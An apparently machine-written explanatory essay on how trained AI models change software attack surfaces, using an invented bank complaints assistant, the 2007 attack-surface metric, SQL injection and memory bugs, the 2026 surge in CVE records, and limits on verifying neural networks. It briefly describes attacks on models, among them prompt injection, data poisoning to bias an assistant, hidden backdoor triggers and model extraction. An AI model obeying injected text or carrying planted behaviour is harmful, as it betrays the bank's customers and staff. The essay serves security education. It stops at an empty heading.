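# How trained AI models change the attack surface of software

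## What is an attack surface, and how does a trained model differ from a written program?

The attack surface of a piece of software is the set of places where an attacker can send data into it or get data out of it. Security engineers have used the term since the early 2000s, at first for operating systems and servers, whose behaviour programmers had written out as instructions. Developers now build a growing share of software by collecting examples of what they want, fitting a very large mathematical function to them, and running the result on whatever people type, say or photograph. Some security specialists think this software is a new kind of target, with weaknesses that the old defences do not address. It also runs on ordinary computers alongside ordinary code, so it has the old weaknesses too. Comparing the two kinds of software requires a definition of attack surface that fits both,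 and some understanding of how a trained model gets its behaviour.

### One task done two ways

A bank, for example, usually takes complaints through a form on its website. The form has fields for the account number, transaction date and amount, a menu of a dozen complaint types, and a box for remarks. A written program processes the form. Its programmer specified that the date must be a valid date, that "card stolen" complaints go to the fraud team, and that remarks can run to 2,000 characters. The program does nothing with the remarks except store them for staff to read.

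The bank could instead let customers write an email in their own words and attach a photograph of a receipt or a letter. An assistant works out what the complaint is about, looks up the account, drafts an answer and passes the hard cases to staff. Banks already do some of this. NatWest Group counts 12.9 million uses of its assistant Cora by retail customers in 2025, and credits AI tools that summarise calls and simplify complaint responses with saving 70,000 hours in its retail business. (NatWest may well have built Cora on other lines than this invented assistant.)

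Nobody wrote a rule by which the assistant recognises a stolen card. Its developers gathered a dataset, meaning a collection of examples, here past complaints paired with the right way to handle them. They also chose a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Those numbers are the weights, and training is the search for weights that work. In the simplest case, with examples x₁ … xₙ and right answers y₁ … yₙ, the training program looks for weights θ that make the average error small:

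(1/n) · Σ ℓ( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here f_θ(x) is the network's output for the input x, and ℓ is a number that grows as the output gets further from the right answer. The training program uses a procedure called gradient descent. It starts from random weights, computes which direction to change each weight to lower the error, changes the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats this many times. Afterwards the developers normally freeze the weights and run the network on new emails. Running a trained model on new input is called inference.

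To handle emails, the bank would want a language model, which is a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text in enormous collections of writing and then to respond to requests. Many current language models also accept images. Few banks would train one from scratch; they would rent or download one and perhaps train it a little more on complaints they have received. The model's input at inference, called the prompt, contains the bank's standing instructions, the customer's email, and any account records that the surrounding software adds. If the model also chooses actions, such as opening a record or paying a refund, and carries them out through software tools, the whole system is called an agent. The mail server, the database, the login system and the code that assembles the prompt are all still written programs.

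### Counting ways in and out

In the early 2000s, people commonly judged whether a new release of a program was more secure than the old one by counting the bugs found in it or the times it appeared in public security bulletins. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (2003), objected that a count of known bugs leaves out the unknown ones, "perhaps the very one that is exploited", and gives a trivial bug the same weight as a disastrous one. They instead counted opportunities for attack. They listed 20 features of Windows that attackers had tended to use, such as open network connections and enabled guest accounts, and scored each for how attractive it was to attackers. By this measure, Windows Server 2003 in its default state was far less exposed than earlier versions. The method's weakness was that the list depended on an expert who knew the history of attacks on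 Windows.

Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007), in *A Formal Model for A System’s Attack Surface*, did away with the list. They described a system together with its environment, which consists of a user (who plays the attacker), a store of data, and the other systems it deals with. The attack surface is then a triple, ⟨M, C, I⟩:

- M is the set of entry points and exit points, the pieces of the system's code through which data comes in or goes out. An entry point is direct if it takes data straight from the environment, and indirect if another piece of the system's own code hands it data that came from outside.
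- C is the set of channels by which the attacker can connect to the system, such as network sockets.
- I is the set of untrusted data items. These are stored things like files, cookies and database records that both the system and the attacker can get at, and that the system reads or writes.

Some of these matter more than others, so each counts according to a ratio: the damage an attacker could do by using it, divided by the effort of getting to use it. Manadhata and colleagues estimated the damage from privileges (a routine that runs with full control of the machine ranks highest), from the protocol of a channel and from the type of a data item. For effort they took the access rights that the attacker must first acquire. Writing der for the damage–effort ratio, the measurement is three sums:

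⟨ Σ der(m) over M, Σ der(c) over C, Σ der(d) over I ⟩

Applied to two programs that serve files over a network, the metric gives ProFTPD a score of ⟨312.99, 1.00, 18.90⟩ and Wu-FTPD a score of ⟨392.33, 1.00, 17.60⟩. ProFTPD is therefore less exposed through its code (the first number) and slightly more exposed through its files (the third). The metric doesn't combine the numbers into a total, so an administrator has to decide whether code or files are the bigger worry.

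The figures measure exposure, not how many bugs either program has. Manadhata and colleagues assumed that every entry point, exit point, channel and data item has a flaw, because nobody can predict where the flaws are. They also proved that if one system's surface contains all of another's and more, then, all else being equal, the set of potential attacks on it is larger. The theorem uses a broad definition of "potential attack", which covers any run in which data enters or leaves the system. There is only partial evidence that the figures reflect real danger. A majority of 20 system administrators agreed with the choice of dimensions, and an analysis of 110 Microsoft bulletins supported the attributes used in the ratio. Nobody had yet checked whether systems with higher scores suffered more attacks.

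### The triple for the bank

Filled in for the two complaint systems, the definition gives roughly this.

| | Complaint form | Complaints assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Entry points | Code that receives the form's fields; the login code | Code that receives emails and opens attachments; code that builds the prompt; the model at inference; code that takes back results from tools |
| Exit points | The confirmation page; code that writes to the complaints database | Replies to customers; requests to look up an account or pay a refund; logs |
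| Channels | The website's connection | Connections to the mail system, the model's provider and each tool |
| Untrusted data items | Stored remarks; cookies | Stored emails and photographs; past conversations; with training included, the dataset |

If the bank keeps the form and adds the assistant beside it, the new attack surface is larger because it contains the old one. If the assistant replaces the form, neither surface contains the other, so the definition doesn't rank them. Someone then has to assign scores, and the method can become unreliable. Manadhata and colleagues gave an example. A system with 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, gets a worse score than a system with a single entry point whose ratio is 999, although most people would feel safer with the first. They didn't expect such extremes among similar systems, which is reasonable for file servers.

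The 2007 scoring is less obviously fair for the assistant. The model is one line in the table, yet everything a customer writes passes through it, and in an agent its output can trigger any tool within its reach. An attacker with only the access rights of anyone who has an email account could do as much damage as the most powerful tool allows. The ratio of damage to access rights is therefore very bad on the 2007 scale. But access rights are a poor measure of effort here, because much of the work of attacking a model lies in finding an input that has the desired effect. The scale doesn't count that work, so the definition of an attack surface carries over to trained models better than the scoring does.

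### Where the training data comes in

The last row of the table depends on where the system ends. If the system is only the running assistant, the dataset lies outside it, because the assistant loads a file of weights when it starts and never reads the old complaints. If the system also includes the programs that collect complaints, clean them and fit the weights, an archived email that a customer sent last year meets both conditions for an untrusted data item. The customer could put text into it, and the routine that loads the dataset, a direct entry point, reads it. That routine passes the text to the training program, an indirect entry point, which produces weights that the email has helped to shape. The 2007 definition covers this case as written, although its examples were all files, cookies and the like.

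The condition about the attacker's access excludes some datasets. A dataset that the bank's staff wrote on a machine no outsider can reach is not an untrusted data item in this sense, assuming no employee has been bribed. Text from the public web clearly is, and language models learn from a lot of it. A file of weights that the bank downloads from a public repository counts even under the narrow boundary if an attacker can upload or alter files there, because the assistant reads that file directly.

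*Software 2.0*, a 2017 essay by Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at the carmaker Tesla, argues that neural networks are a new way of making software, not just another statistical tool. The essay has little to do with security, but it is the best-known argument against engineers who might dispute the wider boundary on the grounds that training happens to a program before it exists. In what Karpathy called Software 1.0, a programmer writes explicit instructions, and each line narrows down which of all possible programs the computer will run. In Software 2.0, the programmer states a goal, such as agreement with a set of examples, and supplies a rough skeleton, the network's architecture. The computer then searches the programs that fit the skeleton for one that meets the goal.

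This leads to an analogy with compiling, in which a tool translates source code into a file that the machine can run. The dataset and the architecture are the source code, training is the compiler, and the finished network is the runnable file. Karpathy's first version of *Software 2.0* used only the word "compile", in quotation marks, and a later revision spelled out the rest. In that revision, the people who label data have become the programmers, and a smaller group maintains the ordinary code around them. Eight years later, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, Karpathy again described specifying an objective and searching for a program by gradient descent. He added that the tasks best suited to this approach are those where a machine can check the result.

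A well-run bank lets few people change its source code, has a colleague review each change, and records who changed what. If the dataset is also source code, then every customer whose complaint ends up in it has contributed a little to the program, quite possibly without anyone reviewing the contribution. The analogy has limits, since an engineer can usually trace a line of source code into the compiled file but cannot trace a training example into the trained model. If anything, that makes the unreviewed contribution more worrying.

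Karpathy acknowledged that training produces large networks that work well although "it's very hard to tell how". In many fields, he expected people to have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't. The networks can also "silently fail", for instance by absorbing biases from training data too large for anyone to examine properly. A written program can fail silently too, but someone can read it. He briefly mentioned adversarial examples, inputs that someone has slightly altered to make a model get them wrong, as a sign of how unintuitive the new software is, but he did not treat them as a reason to hold back.

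Some of the advantages he listed as engineering virtues also affect security. A typical network of the time used little more than two operations, matrix multiplication and the replacement of negative numbers by zero, and its running time and memory use were constant. That leaves little room for several familiar kinds of bug. (Today's language models fit the description less well, because their running time grows with the length of the text.) But in the same first version of the essay, he conceded that training and running a network take a large amount of 1.0 code, which has the usual faults. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, drew on 854 machine-learning code repositories. Among the most frequent vulnerabilities they found were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory,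 and improper input validation, a failure to check that input has an allowed form before acting on it.

### Neelou's comparison

The sharpest statement of the opposite view, that trained software is a different sort of target, comes from a company with something to sell. Adversa AI is an Israeli firm that tests the security of AI systems for paying clients. Its co-founder Eugene Neelou, then its chief technology officer, spoke at the online conference Conf42 on 1 December 2022, as Adversa AI's *MLSecOps* (2022) records, one day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On a slide with the title "AI Attack Surface", Neelou, in *Introducing MLSecOps*, borrowed Karpathy's term and set the two kinds of software side by side in four rows. Lightly reworded, they are:

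| | Traditional software | AI, or Software 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Fixed program logic | Dynamic training of models |
| Workflow | Commands that follow an algorithm | Decisions that follow from learning |
| Interaction | A graphical interface of menus and buttons | A "cognitive" interface of images, voice and text |
| Security issues | Improper validation, faulty access control, wrong configuration | Manipulation, exfiltration and infection of models and datasets |

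Most of this was already in Adversa AI's April 2021 report *The Road to Secure and Trusted AI*, by Neelou and his co-founder, Alex Polyakov. The report contrasted "cognitive interfaces" with menus and buttons. It traced the flaws of older software to badly filtered commands, mishandled data and faulty design, and argued that filtering gets harder when a command can be a picture or a sound. Later in 2021, Neelou and Polyakov presented the four rows in *The History of Adversarial AI* at a security conference in Amsterdam, describing the new software as running on "flexible" training. The 2022 talk replaced "flexible" with "dynamic". If the bank freezes the model's weights before the assistant starts answering customers, it is not clear that either word describes the model an attacker meets.

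The three terms in the bottom right-hand cell also come from the 2021 report and are useful on their own. Manipulation means making a model behave as the attacker wants by choosing its input at inference. A customer might alter the photograph of a receipt so that the assistant reads a larger amount, or get the assistant to do a job the bank never intended. Exfiltration means extracting secret information. By asking many questions and studying the answers, an attacker may be able to learn whether a particular person's complaint was in the training data, or gather enough input–output pairs to train a copy of the model. Copying the weights from a badly protected server is also exfiltration, though by a more conventional method. Infection means corrupting a dataset or a model before use. Someone could send the bank many invented complaints in the hope that the next round of training teaches the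 assistant to side with a certain merchant. The bank could also download a model that already contains a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

Academic classifications use slightly different categories. Foundjem and colleagues distinguish evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference (by which they mean inferring private facts). Evasion falls under manipulation, poisoning under infection, and extraction and inference under exfiltration. A taxonomy from the American standards agency, NIST (2025), sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It is more precise but much harder to remember.

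Manipulation uses an entry point, exfiltration usually uses an exit point, and infection uses an untrusted data item, so all three fit the 2007 definition. Despite its title, Neelou's slide lists attacks, whereas Manadhata and colleagues would list the parts of the system that an attacker can use. Foundjem and colleagues come closer to the 2007 definition in their table of traditional and machine-learning threats, which gives the attack surface for machine-learning threats as training-data pipelines, learned parameters and inputs at inference.

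Adversa has an obvious interest in the gap being wide. Neelou's closing points included the claims that every AI system is "vulnerable by design" and that traditional security products do not help. But in the same talk, Neelou recommended secure coding and secure communications, and urged the audience to protect the whole system as well as the model. The 2021 report goes further and observes that most attacks on AI "resemble traditional application security attacks". As of November 2026, along with its testing service, Adversa AI sells a layer that watches what coding agents do and blocks dangerous actions, which is largely a conventional control. This doesn't make the comparison wrong, but its four rows need testing, and Adversa itself did not always hold to the strong version.

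A couple of the rows look doubtful even without evidence from attacks. The interaction row contrasts kinds of interface, which is a separate matter from whether the software behind them was trained or written. Adversa's own list of AI applications that researchers have attacked includes malware detectors, which take program files, and data analytics, and neither needs a conversation or a photograph. Conversely, the bank's form has a box for free text, and a written program handles it.

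The row on security issues compares mistakes that let attackers into written programs (improper validation and wrong configuration) with what attackers do to trained models (manipulation, exfiltration and infection). Attackers do much the same to written programs, such as when they slip commands into input fields, steal customer records or plant malicious code in updates. If the row listed attacks for both, the two columns would look much more alike, and any remaining difference would have to lie in how the underlying flaws arise and whether anyone can repair them.

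## How do security flaws arise in written programs, and how are they repaired?

A security flaw in a written program usually starts as a programmer's assumption about what other people will send it. When someone sends something else, the program still follows its instructions and does something its owner never meant to allow. Neelou's slide lists improper validation, faulty access control and wrong configuration as the security issues of traditional software. The bank's complaint form could easily have all three.

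Suppose the form lets customers attach documents and fetch them again by name. The program adds the name to the location of the customer's folder and opens whatever file it finds there. But a file name can contain the notation for "go up one folder", and if the program doesn't check for it, a customer can read files elsewhere on the server. This flaw is an example of improper validation. OpenEMR, a free medical-records program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use, had a similar flaw in 2026. One of its routines accepted a file location from the user without adequate checks. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attackers using the flaw to read the database password and plant their own files on test servers that the security firm VulnCheck had set up.

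Access control fails when a program doesn't check whether users are allowed to see the data they request. The bank's website might show complaint 5210 to any logged-in customer who requests it. A customer could then change the number to 5211 and read a stranger's complaint. Stricter input validation wouldn't help, because both requests are well formed. The repair is a line of code that checks whether the complaint belongs to the logged-in customer. The hard part is remembering to include that check on every route to the data.

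A program can be configured insecurely even when its code is fine. The bank's staff might leave the database open to the internet, or never change its default password. The enabled guest accounts that Howard and colleagues counted in Windows are another example. Staff can repair such a flaw by changing a setting, and a manufacturer can prevent it for all its customers by shipping safer settings.

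The non-profit MITRE runs a public catalogue of these mistakes, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Version 5.0 lists 956 weaknesses, according to CWE's *News & Events* (2026). Each year MITRE ranks the worst 25 by how often they turn up in newly recorded vulnerabilities and how severe those vulnerabilities are on average. The latest ranking, from December 2025, draws on 39,080 vulnerabilities. Its top three are cross-site scripting, SQL injection and cross-site request forgery, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed*. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* reports that missing authorization, the complaint 5211 problem, climbed five places to fourth.

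The form's remarks box could allow cross-site scripting. If staff read the remarks in a web browser and the page inserts the text as the customer typed it, a small program typed into a remark will run in the browser of any employee who opens the remark, with that employee's access. As in SQL injection, the computer executes text that it should only have stored or displayed.

### SQL injection and its repair

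SQL is the language in which programs give commands to most databases. Suppose the bank adds a page where customers look up their complaints by surname and account number. For the surname, a careless programmer might build the command by joining pieces of text:

`"SELECT * FROM complaints WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"`

If the customer types Smith, the database receives a command ending in `surname = 'Smith'` and looks for that name. If the customer types O'Brien, the command ends in `surname = 'O'Brien'`. The apostrophe in the name closes the quotation early, so the database tries to read the rest of the name as part of the SQL command instead of as data, and the search fails with an error.

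An attacker would follow the apostrophe with valid SQL. For example, a condition that is true of every row could make the page list every customer's complaints. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that an innocent field can let an attacker extract or change a whole database, or even run code on its server. He writes mainly about prompt injection, in which a language model obeys text it should only have processed, and treats SQL injection as the older attack that engineers know how to fix.

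The fix is the parameterised query. The program first sends the database a command with a gap in it:

`SELECT * FROM complaints WHERE surname = ?`

The database determines the structure of this command before it receives a surname. The program then sends the surname separately, and the database compares it with the stored surnames, character by character. O'Brien can therefore find his complaint, and if an attacker types SQL into the box, the database only searches for it as a surname.

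Banning apostrophes would have been a worse repair. It would turn away real customers, and it wouldn't protect a numeric field, where an attacker can alter the command without one. The mistake was mixing a valid surname with the command. In a parameterised query, the question mark can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column, so a program that lets users choose how to sort their results has to pick the column from its own list. The protection also covers only the queries that use it, so the flaw returns if another programmer later inserts the stored surname directly into the text of a different command.

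David C also wrote in December 2025 that SQL injection is "now rarely seen in websites", yet it placed second in MITRE's ranking that same month. Both could be true if large, well-kept sites have mostly fixed it while many smaller products have not, since MITRE counts every product with a recorded flaw. Attackers still look for it. VulnCheck's OpenEMR servers recorded 1,053 attacks between 9 and 27 November 2026, and 56% of them used a single SQL injection flaw. The attacks came from only 12 internet addresses and targeted machines that VulnCheck had deliberately left vulnerable, so they show what attackers try but not how many clinics they broke into.

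### Code and data in memory

Buffer overflows involve a similar confusion at a lower level. When a program calls one of its own routines, it stores the address where it should resume afterwards, often close to the memory that the routine uses for input. If the routine copies in more input than that memory can hold, the excess may overwrite the stored address. The processor then resumes at an address the attacker chose. In the simplest version of the attack, that address contains the attacker's input, which the processor runs as instructions.

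An ordinary computer keeps instructions and data in the same memory, as bytes that look alike. Processors have long been able to mark regions of memory as data only and refuse to execute them. This stopped the simplest attacks, so attackers began running fragments of the program's own code, in an order they chose, instead of supplying their own instructions. A newer defence, Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, labels blocks of memory and the pointers meant for them, and stops the program when the labels don't match. There are only 16 labels, so a stray pointer will sometimes match by chance. David C loosely describes the extension as enforcing the separation of data from instructions.

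So the fix for memory errors is less complete than the fix for SQL injection. Languages that check the bounds of every block of memory prevent most of these errors, but much existing code is written in C and C++, which don't make those checks. Out-of-bounds writes still ranked fifth in MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses.

### Input as a language

A program must first work out what it has received. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (December 2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued that most security flaws start in this step, which programmers tend to write by hand and in a hurry. They used formal language theory, in which a language is a set of strings of characters. The valid inputs to a program form a language, L, and the code that checks the input is a recogniser, which should accept any string in L and reject all others. An attacker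 sends either a string that the recogniser accepts although the programmer never meant L to contain it, or one that makes the recogniser itself misbehave.

Some languages need a more powerful recogniser than others. Linguist Noam Chomsky ranked them in a hierarchy, of which three levels matter here:

- A regular language, such as the set of dates in the form 05/12/2026, needs only a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Most of the patterns that programmers write to check input, known as regular expressions, describe such machines.
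- A context-free language allows structures inside structures, such as brackets within brackets. Its recogniser also needs a stack, a pile of notes about what is still open.
- At the top are languages that only a general-purpose computer can recognise, and for some of them no program can always give a correct yes or no.

A recogniser from a lower level can't do the work of a higher one. If a machine has k states and is fed 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k opening brackets, there are k + 1 cases, so two different numbers of brackets, i and j, must leave it in the same state. If it then correctly accepts i closing brackets after i opening ones, it also wrongly accepts i closing brackets after j opening ones. SQL allows brackets within brackets, so a simple pattern can't describe exactly the valid SQL commands. Sassaman and colleagues saw this as one reason developers kept failing to filter out SQL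 injection with regular expressions. They recommended identifying the small part of SQL that an application needs and generating a recogniser for it.

Their rule for designers is to keep the input language as simple as the job allows. A comment box with a length limit is about as simple as input can be. An attached PDF is more complex because it can contain JavaScript programs, and the file's safety then depends on what those programs do.

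No checker can tell in every case whether an input is valid. Suppose the inputs are programs, and an input is valid if running it never deletes a file. For any program P, we can construct an input that runs a harmless simulation of P and then deletes a file. This input is invalid exactly if P finishes. A checker that was right about every input could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

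Sassaman and colleagues also applied the point to SQL, because recursive queries, a later addition to the language, made it capable of any computation. But their longer report of the same year, *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011), notes that three popular databases parse SQL with a fairly simple kind of context-free grammar, so a computer can always decide whether a command is grammatical. It can't decide in general what a sufficiently complicated command will do. The limit therefore applies when "valid" means "harmless", which is usually what a defender cares about.

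In practice, a checker can refuse every file it can't confirm is safe, though this also turns away some harmless ones, or the program can open the file with a time limit and no access to anything valuable. The inputs to written programs can't always be fully validated, but the bank's form is safe to validate because its designers kept it simple.

The theory also covers programs that read the same input differently. Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates, and in 2009 Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman tested how various programs read unusual ones. Given a certificate with several names, one widely used library returned only the first, Internet Explorer accepted others further along, and Firefox could accept any name at all. An attacker could exploit this disagreement to pass off a certificate for one site as a bank's. An algorithm can decide whether two grammars describe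 the same set of strings when the languages are simple, but for more complicated languages this problem is also undecidable, so testing may never find all the disagreements.

That discovery is probably the best evidence for the approach, because the theory suggested where to look. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* argues from cases like this and does not compare flaw rates between programs that do and don't follow its rule. It also concedes that a system with a perfect recogniser could still be exploited. Such a recogniser would still accept the request for complaint 5211, for example.

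### From report to patch

Suppose a researcher finds the flaw in the surname search. An engineer first reproduces it, which is easy because the name O'Brien causes the same error every time. The engineer then follows the surname through the code to the line that joins it to the command, and replaces that line with a parameterised query. The engineer also adds a regression test, a small program that searches for O'Brien and checks that exactly the right complaints come back. The test runs automatically after every later change, so anyone who reintroduces the flaw finds out before it reaches customers. Some flaws are harder to repair because they appear only when two events coincide within a fraction of a second, or because they lie in the design rather than in a single line.

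If a flaw is in a product that many organisations use, they all need to hear about it. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known flaw an identifier, so that the manufacturer, the researcher and the customer's security team know they mean the same one. Organisations with permission to assign these identifiers, such as VulnCheck, publish a record that names the product and describes the flaw. The record often includes a CWE entry, which identifies the kind of mistake behind the flaw. Flaws and incorrect settings in one bank's private website normally get no CVE record, so the list misses many security problems.

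Researchers who find a flaw have customarily told the software's manufacturer first and given it about 90 days to prepare a patch, a corrected version of the code, before going public. Publication also helps attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one. Early in 2026, an AI agent found a serious flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news story about Google's threat research, reports that one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more groups were doing so within seven.

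A patch protects only those who have installed it, and estimates of how much time defenders usually have vary widely. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites VulnCheck's median gap between publication and exploitation, which was 120 days in 2025 and 80 in the first half of 2026. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, gives a mean of minus seven days, which *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) explains as attacks often starting a week before a patch exists. The two figures are unlikely to cover the same set of flaws, and a mean can differ widely from a median even when they do.

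### The flood of 2026

By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for the year. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. FIRST, an international association of security teams, had predicted 66,000, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*. Microsoft alone published 1,415 advisories in October, compared with usually about 100 a month before June, according to Dontje's *There's only so much code* (2026).

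Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase in reported flaws to people searching code with AI, and Dontje finds that most of the flaws come from old code in widely used products, some of it decades old. The increase does not mean that programmers suddenly became twice as careless. Many of the unknown bugs that worried Howard and colleagues became known in 2026, which left the programs no more exposed than before, except that publication helps attackers. Part of the increase is also clerical. According to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, more organisations can now issue CVE identifiers.

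Attackers use few of these flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%, or 1,363 entries in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and the share has stayed steady. Dontje reports attacks on only 3 of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release. Zero Day Clock refuses to divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published, largely because of the extra issuers, so the 1.4% is best taken as a rough indication. Catalogues also miss some exploited flaws. VulnCheck saw attackers use eight OpenEMR flaws on its test servers, and none of them was in the official catalogue of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency.

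Even if attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, they exploit many more when the total doubles. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) reports that CISA added 324 flaws to its catalogue of known exploited flaws in 2026 up to 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025. Google's researchers found 141 flaws that attackers had exploited in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025.

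Few organisations can patch everything at this rate. In June, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and let the others wait. The urgency depends on whether the system faces the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. In the worst cases, agencies have three days to make the repair and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Since October, the volunteers who maintain curl, a data transfer tool built into many other products, have taken reports of low and medium severity in public so that more people can help with the repairs. They keep only the serious ones private. More than 90% of the reports they had received in recent years were not serious enough to be kept private under this procedure.

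Dontje expects the numbers to level off and then fall, once maintainers have worked through the old code and new projects check their code with AI before release. The numbers also spiked and then fell after earlier discoveries of new kinds of bug. The forecast seems plausible for a fixed body of old code, because a repaired flaw with a good regression test tends to stay repaired. But OpenEMR alone accounted for more than 100 new CVE records in November, which suggests that maintainers still have plenty to work through.

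## Why can a trained model not be checked and patched line by line?

The engineer who repaired the surname search knew what the page should do, could reproduce the error at will, and could trace the surname to the line that mishandled it. Suppose the bank's assistant wrongly tells a customer that the bank never refunds payments made with a stolen card. Anyone who knows the policy can see the mistake, but no document sets out the right reply to every possible email, the same email may get a correct reply next time, and no line of code contains the error.

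### Examples instead of a specification

Thorough checking needs a specification, which *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines as "a precise, mathematical statement of what the system is supposed to do". The specification for the surname search is short because the search only has to return every complaint filed under a given surname and account number, and no others. *RBT4DNN* (2025) explains that makers of aircraft and medical devices have to trace each test to the requirement it supports. That is much harder when a component has learned to interpret images, because the requirement is difficult to state in terms of pixels.

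Most people can recognise a handwritten 7, but nobody can list the arrangements of pixels that count as one, even in the 28-by-28-pixel images of MNIST, a standard collection for testing image recognition. According to *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), writing such a definition by hand would be no easier than programming the recogniser directly, which training was meant to avoid. Researchers who want to verify a network have therefore used the data as the specification, requiring that any image close enough to a known 7 also be classified as a 7. On MNIST, these neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images. Specifications based on patterns of neuron activity shared by images of the same digit covered up to 84%. But these patterns come from the trained network, so if training went wrong, the specification may contain the same error.

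Partial specifications are more realistic than complete ones. For ordinary code, a useful one is that the program never tries to follow a memory address that points to nothing, which makes sense whatever the program is for. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) calls for an equivalent for trained models. One candidate is that a small change to the input should not change the answer. This can't hold everywhere for a model that sorts inputs into categories, because if someone gradually turns an image of a 1 into a 7, its category has to change at some point.

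The bank can also write partial specifications, such as a rule that the assistant never pays a refund above £100 without an employee's approval. Ordinary code around the model can enforce that rule, but not a requirement that the assistant give correct advice about refunds.

### Too many inputs to test one by one

There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, far too many to test. The bank's form has even more possible inputs. Its remarks box holds 2,000 characters, and if customers can choose from 100 different characters, there are 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible remarks of full length. Testers can still check how the program handles all of them, because it has a branch that stores remarks of up to 2,000 characters and rejects longer ones. They can try one remark of 2,000 characters and one of 2,001, then spend a few minutes reading the code to confirm that nothing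 else about a remark affects whether the program stores it.

A neural network also has something like branches. In a common design, each neuron passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so for any input it is either on or off. A small network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off, and each combination is a different calculation. Nobody chose the boundaries between these combinations to match meaningful cases, so testing one input per case isn't enough.

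### Which weights caused the error?

The engineer could record every multiplication that led to the wrong reply about refunds. The record would be nearly useless, because an enormous number of weights contributed to that reply and most of them also contribute to correct replies.

Some researchers hope to read a network as one reads a computer program. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes this ambition and two obstacles to it. A single neuron may play a part in several unrelated features of the computation. Even if researchers separate the features, they may find large weights connecting two that never occur together, so the connection appears to have a role that it doesn't have. To study these misleading weights, Turner and colleagues trained a single-layer language model, far smaller than anything a bank would use.

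Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks trained networks are much less tangled than they seem. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attributes the best-known evidence of tangling to flaws in an early image model and to weak tools. With ordinary improvements to that model's architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, and Cammarata believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, finding faults will become much easier, but fixing them may still be awkward. A neuron that clearly responds to refunds presumably helps with every email about refunds, so changing it to correct one reply could spoil others.

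Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic used to work mainly towards a full understanding of networks. Over the past year it has turned to research that benefits safety sooner, including finding the causes of particular cases of bad behaviour.

### Is the training "dynamic"?

Neelou's slide contrasted the "fixed program logic" of traditional software with the "dynamic training of models". In 2016, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* likewise described systems that evolve as they meet new data, and treated a network whose training was "frozen" as a simpler, though still hard, case. Deployed language models are now normally frozen. The bank's assistant uses the same file of weights for its first customer in the morning and its last at night. Its behaviour can still change in four ways.

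Developers may retrain the model, which means producing new weights from a new or larger dataset. The result is in effect a new program, so old test results are only a rough guide to its behavior. If the bank rents its model, the supplier may retrain it on its own schedule.

Developers may instead fine-tune the model, which means training its existing weights further on a smaller set of examples, such as last month's complaints. The model keeps most of its earlier abilities, but the developers get no list of what has changed.

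A model can also learn from its users while it is running. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from conversations, and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist abuse. Some of the posts came from a function that repeated what users told it to, so learning was only part of the problem. Developers today are more likely to collect conversations, screen them and use them in a later round of training.

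Finally, the context can change while the weights stay the same. For example, the bank may edit its standing instructions, a new note may appear in the customer's account, or the conversation may get longer. A written program also behaves differently when its database changes, but its programmers decided which entries matter and how.

Random sampling is a separate issue from whether a model can be checked line by line, since ordinary programs can draw random numbers too. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually draws one at random. The same weights can therefore give different replies to the same prompt. Always taking the most probable piece removes most of this variation.

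"Learned" therefore describes the model that an attacker usually meets better than "dynamic" does, because training mostly changes a model between releases, much as programmers change their code. Testers still need to distinguish the possible causes when an attack works on Monday and fails on Tuesday. The supplier may have repaired the model, the bank may have edited the prompt, or the attacker may just have been unlucky.

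### What a test can establish

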